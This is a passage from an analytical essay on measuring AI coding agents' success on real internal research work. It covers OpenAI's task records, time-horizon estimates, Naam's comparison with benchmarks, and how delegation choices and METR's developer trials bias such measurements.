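In all of these tests, someone chose and prepared the tasks in advance. AI companies also keep records of the work their own staff give to agents every day, including vague requests and poorly documented code. Nobody has tidied this work up for a benchmark, but it may not be representative, because staff decide what to delegate partly by guessing what an agent can do.

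### Research tasks at OpenAI

The most detailed record comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on November 18 with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". It estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of task length:

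| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September 6 report with the same main title, explains how the company made its first estimates of this kind. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take to do them and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

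Nobody timed people doing these tasks, so many of the tasks may be in the wrong group. A fourfold error, which is typical of METR's own estimates, could put a one-hour task in the four-to-eight-hour group.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could matter even more for messy work. Suppose 30 of 100 delegated tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks. The success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The 30 unclear tasks are probably messier than average, because an outcome is hardest to establish when the goal is vague or nobody can yet tell whether the result is useful.

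The September report found that success rates generally rose from January to July, but that agents still needed a lot of steering. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was also true in March, when agents finished 13% of such tasks alone, their success rate when people could intervene was at least 26%. The November figures use an updated methodology, so they are not directly comparable with the September figures.

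OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition covers only well-defined tasks and allows for human direction, the announcement can be consistent with a success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

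### Watching training runs and writing inference code

Success varied widely between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes, from August 1 to October 18 agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the code that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

METR's messiness factors would not predict this difference. One factor is a changing environment, and a training run changes while the agent monitors it. Inference code is more stable, and a programmer can usually test whether it is correct and how fast it runs. On these features alone, monitoring looks messier, yet agents did much better at it.

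Monitoring is probably less demanding in other ways too. It often produces a short report, and if most runs have no problems, an agent that reports none will usually be right. Inference code has to be correct and fast, and it has to fit into a large system that the company's engineers know far better than the agent does. METR's list has no factor for that kind of insider knowledge.

The tasks may also differ in length. With METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling, the inference tasks would have to be about 16 times as long as the monitoring tasks for length to explain the whole difference.

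In interviews summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", weaknesses that success rates do not capture. They said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Agents' success rates on planning would therefore have little effect on the overall figures.

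### What the success rates imply about time horizons

OpenAI's two length groups are enough for a rough estimate of a time horizon on internal work. Taking the middle of each group on a logarithmic scale gives tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. METR's formula can then be fitted to the two success rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling of task length | 0.69 | 0.46 |
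| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The slopes are close to the 0.6 typical of METR's tasks. Task length therefore seems to predict success on OpenAI's internal work, unlike on the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index*.

The estimated 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October. Fixing the slope at 0.6 in both months instead gives a doubling time of 4.0 months for the shorter tasks and 3.3 months for the longer ones. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months on mostly clean tasks is between these two. The 80% horizon barely grew, because success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve.

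The 80% figures are much less certain because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes. Rounding the success rates to whole percentages can by itself put the March estimate anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October estimate anywhere from 12 to 20. Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, a small change in the success rate could move the 80% horizon across most of that range.

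### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The best-known argument that agents are much weaker on real work than benchmarks suggest is based on the 80% horizon. In September, Ramez Naam argued against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), a guest essay for the economics blog Noahpinion. In his November article, he compared OpenAI's and Google's records of internal work with the horizons that benchmarks imply.

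Naam's benchmark figure is an indirect estimate that converts the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining the results of many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. For the best models on September 1, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. He reports that this is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the estimate for Google's. Dividing 1,602 minutes by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is at the lower end of the range from the rough fit above.

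The 133-fold ratio exaggerates the gap between benchmarks and real work, because the best model on a given date may be stronger than the models that produced the internal records. When Naam matched the models, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours for the matched models. He also compared the records with the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress written by the forecasters who run the AI Futures Project, and found ratios of 111 and 114.

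A 33-fold ratio between different kinds of work is not unusual. METR found larger ratios between software and visual computer use, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. But Naam's comparison is more troubling for benchmarks because OpenAI's records and METR's suite both consist largely of software and AI research.

The choice of an 80% success rate accounts for part of the ratio. With METR's typical slope, a 50% horizon is about five times as long as an 80% horizon, so the matched models would have a 50% benchmark horizon of about 33 hours. That is 15 times the 2.2 hours from the fit to OpenAI's October figures. Epoch AI has similarly noted, about METR's chart, that the length of a horizon depends strongly on the required reliability.

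Another part of the gap may come from how the human times were estimated. METR measures how long a task takes someone without inside knowledge, and its contractors needed five to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long one of its own researchers would take, the tasks would take longer by METR's measure. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by five to 18 gives about two to seven. This adjustment relies on only four issues from one repository, but it is large enough that Naam's ratio cannot be attributed to messiness alone.

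The two measures also treat human help differently. In METR's tests, nobody interrupts the agent. A researcher at OpenAI who sees an agent heading in the wrong direction might correct it after five minutes. The task then no longer counts as completed without intervention, even if the agent would have noticed the mistake itself.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose slowly between June and October. The fit to the March and October figures weakly supports this at 80%. At 50%, it shows agents improving at close to the benchmark pace, so the size of any gap in trend depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

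### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from readers: the capability index may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

The index estimates a time horizon only indirectly, and a model could raise its score through gains in mathematics that do little for its performance on software tasks. Any error in the conversion carries over in full to the ratio. However, other evidence also points to a large gap. METR directly measured an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, already six times the 12 minutes at OpenAI. The matched models' 50% horizon of 33 hours also roughly agrees with press accounts of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, according to which the best agents can do tasks of about a working week.

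Anthropic has not published comparable data, so it is hard to check whether it is ahead. Naam criticises the company for this and makes little use of its figures. Anthropic does publish a related measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise. It adds that some of the ratings behind the figure came from Claude. OpenAI counts only tasks completed without intervention, so its 46% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%.

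METR's outside assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This rate does not show how well the models perform on messy internal work. Anthropic could also be well ahead without contradicting the records from OpenAI and Google, which describe the experience of those companies' own staff.

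The objection about impossible tasks is stronger at 80% success than at 50%. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to get good results from an idea that doesn't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, and most of METR's human times come from people who completed the task. If one in five of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of them.

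If the impossible tasks are spread evenly over both length groups, agents would have succeeded in October on 57.5% of the feasible shorter tasks (46% divided by 0.8) and 44% of the feasible longer ones. Refitting with these rates gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16, which would cut the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold. Impossible tasks would then explain a large part of the gap, but far from all of it.

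In Google's safety report for its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development, though it says some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. OpenAI likewise holds that humans are still central to AI development, as quoted by Udinmwen (2026) in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

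These statements are compatible with agents improving rapidly at individual tasks. If agents speed up only some steps in a project, the remaining steps take up a growing share of the time and limit the overall gain.

### How delegation changes as agents improve

Success rates from everyday use depend on which tasks people hand over as well as on how good the agents are. If people respond to a better agent by giving it harder work, the overall success rate can stay the same while the agent improves at everything. In this invented example, researchers delegate 100 tasks in each period:

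| | Routine tasks | Harder tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 of 100 |
| Later agent | 24 of 30 (80%) | 28 of 70 (40%) | 52 of 100 |

The later agent's success rate is 20 percentage points higher on both kinds of task, but its overall success rate is still 52%, so someone who looked only at the last column would see no progress.

OpenAI's grouping by human time removes part of this problem, because it compares two-hour tasks with other two-hour tasks. But it does not separate clean tasks from messy ones of the same length. Researchers might first delegate three-hour jobs with a clear goal and a test suite, and later delegate three-hour jobs with a vague request and an undocumented system. The group's success rate would then understate how much the agents had improved.

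Selection can also make progress look faster than it is. As people learn which jobs agents do well, they can raise the success rate by delegating more of those jobs. If agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding, researchers who had delegated only inference coding could raise their overall success rate from 25% to 46% by making monitoring 39% of what they delegate. That is almost the same as the actual rise on tasks of two to four hours, and it requires no improvement in the agents. The example is extreme, since OpenAI's researchers delegate many other kinds of work.

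Both kinds of change seem to have occurred at OpenAI. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. It also found notable increases in monitoring and technical help. In November, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% can't be attributed to capability alone.

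Delegation grew so fast that the mix of delegated work almost certainly changed. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent computing a day at list prices, and the research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. By October, the median was $2,400 a day, and the average researcher's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. Part of the rise in dollar value may come from more expensive models.

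Cheap attempts also encourage people to delegate tasks on which the agent will probably fail. If an agent has a probability p of completing a task that would take a person T hours, and giving the instructions and checking the result takes c hours, delegation saves time on average when

pT > c

A three-hour task that takes 20 minutes to explain and check is worth delegating at any success rate above 11%. Inference code could therefore be worth delegating at a 25% success rate, and a researcher running several agents at once has little reason to wait for 80% reliability. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

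Messy tasks usually take longer to explain and check. If a task that would take a person three hours needs 90 minutes of explaining and checking, the agent must succeed more than half the time to be worth using. People would then hand over clean tasks even when the agent will probably fail, but messy tasks only when they expect it to succeed. Success rates on the two kinds of task could therefore look similar in the records even if agents were much worse at messy work in general, because the records would leave out the messy tasks they would probably fail.

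A company could correct for some of this by keeping a fixed sample of past requests and running each new model on all of them. It could also have agents attempt a random sample of all the work its researchers plan to do, including tasks they would normally do themselves.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

Random assignment solves the selection problem if people accept it. In 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The trial measured how long people took with AI's help, so it could detect a benefit even from agents that rarely finish a job alone. The developers were slower when they could use AI.

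The developers worked on code they knew well, and at least two of the projects were large. METR (2025) reports 8 million lines of code for stdlib-js and 100,000 for hypothesis. These conditions are hard for an agent, which lacks the developers' knowledge of the project.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes a follow-up study whose data suggest that newer models materially speed up developers. METR also concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

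Some developers declined to join the follow-up, and others withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed them up. The study therefore lost the work that AI was likely to help with most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data show. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 30 minutes but makes no difference to the rest. AI then reduces the total from 20 hours to 12.5, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the saving on the remaining six is only 12.5%.

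Developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task took no longer reflected how much of the developer's own time it used. For example, three tasks that each take two hours by hand would take a developer six hours. If three agents work on them in parallel and each takes three hours, each task takes 50% longer, but the developer finishes all three in half the time. A trial that compares each task's start-to-finish time would record a slowdown.

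METR has since explored other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Epoch AI took a related approach with Codex's public code, asking language models to estimate how long each change merged by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which contributors worked represented more than 24 hours of this estimated effort, up from 2% a year earlier.

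Merged changes are closer to finished work than tasks that a classifier marked as successful, because someone decided to include the changes in the product. But Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. A change that would have taken a person three days is also not necessarily worth three days of work.
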